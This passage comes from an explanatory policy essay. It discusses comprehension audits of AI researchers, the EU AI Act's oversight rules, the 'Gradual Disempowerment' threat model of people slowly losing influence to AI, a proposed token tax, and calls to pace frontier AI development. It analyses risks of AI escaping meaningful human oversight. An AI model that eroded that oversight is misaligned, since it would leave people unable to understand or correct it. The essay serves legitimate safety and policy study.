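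The auditors might also go easy on a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues would like an outside body to choose the auditors, and would eventually make audits compulsory so that careful companies didn't fall behind careless ones. Another objection is that AI could review the work instead of people. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be reliable enough. This is a good reply for now, though the evidence could change.

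Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. The first trial would not require the company to stop anything, and finding few gaps in understanding would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work or the questions might be too easy. The trial could still usefully test whether two auditors who grade separately meet the target of agreeing at least 90 percent of the time. If they don't, an oral examination would avoid the false precision of a capability test, but its result would depend on who asked the questions.

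### How Article 14 differs

The requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a different group, the people who oversee high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must design the systems to make that oversight possible. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a pass mark or requires anything like an oral examination.

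Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The list of high-risk uses does not include writing code for the next AI model. The Act would therefore do more to ensure real oversight by a bank clerk who approves loans with AI than by a researcher who approves changes to the AI itself.

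Bodkin and colleagues mention closer precedents. American nuclear operators, for example, must pass an examination to get a personal licence. But their examiners can mark the answers against well-established physics, and no comparable theory exists for how a large AI model behaves.

### Remedies for a gradual loss

Comprehension audits would do little to help a country where AI engineers fully understood AI but other workers had lost their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for that problem.

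*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes starting by measuring the loss of human influence. Besides labour's share of income, it calls for statisticians to estimate AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. It also calls for research into whether there are tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence. If there are, even a gradual loss would need something like a red line.

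Governments could also limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human decisions in important matters, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing the income they produce. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that unilaterally gives up the benefits of AI may end up weaker than countries that don't.

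Other remedies would make people more powerful. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests. Kulveit and colleagues would also require AI systems to produce laws and scientific results that people can follow without help. This requirement overlaps with the moving-threshold view, but it is only one of their many proposals.

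The last remedy in "Gradual Disempowerment" is "ecosystem alignment", which means finding out how a whole society of people and AI systems could go on serving people. It is the most ambitious remedy and the least developed. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Until someone does, the stopgaps deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because a temporary rule that keeps people in important jobs also preserves their ability to take those jobs back.

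### The token tax

One such stopgap is a tax on AI use. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. With a 10 percent tax, an AI company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so Argentina could tax Argentinians' use of a model running on computers in Texas.

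A company could cheat by underreporting its tokens, so the firm that rents it computers would check the reports against its own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, they would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that only the inspection would work at present. Companies that run free models on their own machines could escape altogether unless governments tracked advanced chips.

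Irwin and colleagues share the fear that a government that depends on AI revenue will neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. They conclude that countries should pass a token tax soon, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. But the tax is itself a source of AI revenue, so it could create the dependence they want to prevent.

Their design reduces this danger by taxing only final consumption, meaning what people buy for themselves, so the government would collect more when households had money to spend. The protection disappears if that money comes from the government. A household that received $1,000 a month and spent $220 of it on AI services, including the tax, would send $20 back. The other $980 would have to come from somewhere else, such as a tax on AI companies' profits, and the comparison with oil states would apply again.

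Taxing only final consumption also means that an insurer could replace 500 claims handlers with AI and pay no tax on it, because it would be using the AI to produce something else. One of those handlers would pay the tax when she used a chatbot at home to look for work. Irwin and colleagues exempt businesses to avoid discouraging investment, a standard economic argument. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with their other aim of stopping the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

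Alaska gives some idea of how a payment from the state can affect people's influence. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. Residents couldn't go on strike against an oil fund, but they could vote. In 2018 they elected a governor who had promised full payments, though the legislature still paid much less than that the next year. Voting gave residents some power over the money, but the state also still needed them as workers.

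How a government spends the revenue therefore matters at least as much as how it raises it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest paying for human participation in important sectors. In the tax-office example, the money could pay for the reserve of 1,000 assessors. A strike by them would have little effect, because AI could cover their work, but they would preserve the country's ability to take the work back. Monthly payments of the same total value would relieve more poverty but preserve none of that ability.

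### Whether slowing AI would help people catch up

Some AI leaders now want to slow AI down to gain time. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said developers might have to pace their work so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

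Anthropic then delayed training its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment for the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

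The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the true figure is probably a little higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later model can benefit from six more weeks of ideas. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since one company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

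A repeated delay would do more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. In a passage Lifland quotes, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found, using the AI Futures Project's model, that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During either wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

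The earlier worked example, in which AI capability doubled every year and human understanding started three doublings ahead, shows how much depends on what people do with the time gained by a pause or slowdown. The table shows when capability would pass understanding if all AI progress stopped for a year before that point, or if capability doubled every two years from the start.

| Human understanding | No slowdown | One-year stop | AI doubles every two years |
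|---|---|---|---|
| doubles every 3 years | 4.5 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| stays the same | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| halves every 6 years | about 2.6 years | about 3.4 years | 4.5 years |

A one-year pause in AI progress gains people eighteen months if their understanding is growing and about ten months if it is shrinking. A lasting slowdown helps far more than a single pause, especially when understanding is growing, because it makes the gap close more slowly.

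Anthropic's six weeks would cover only half of the proposed trial of comprehension audits. Its interpretability team plans around results that may take 18 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. Amodei believes stopping is neither possible nor desirable, and puts more weight on what American companies and lawmakers can do. Lifland's timescale is more realistic for human understanding, because training a specialist takes years.

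None of these proposals would slow the spread of AI that already exists. Even if AI research stopped completely, a ministry could replace its clerks with an existing model, and the clerks would start to forget their work just as quickly. To protect human influence through a slowdown, a government would also have to limit how fast its offices hand work over to AI, or pay some of the clerks to keep doing it.
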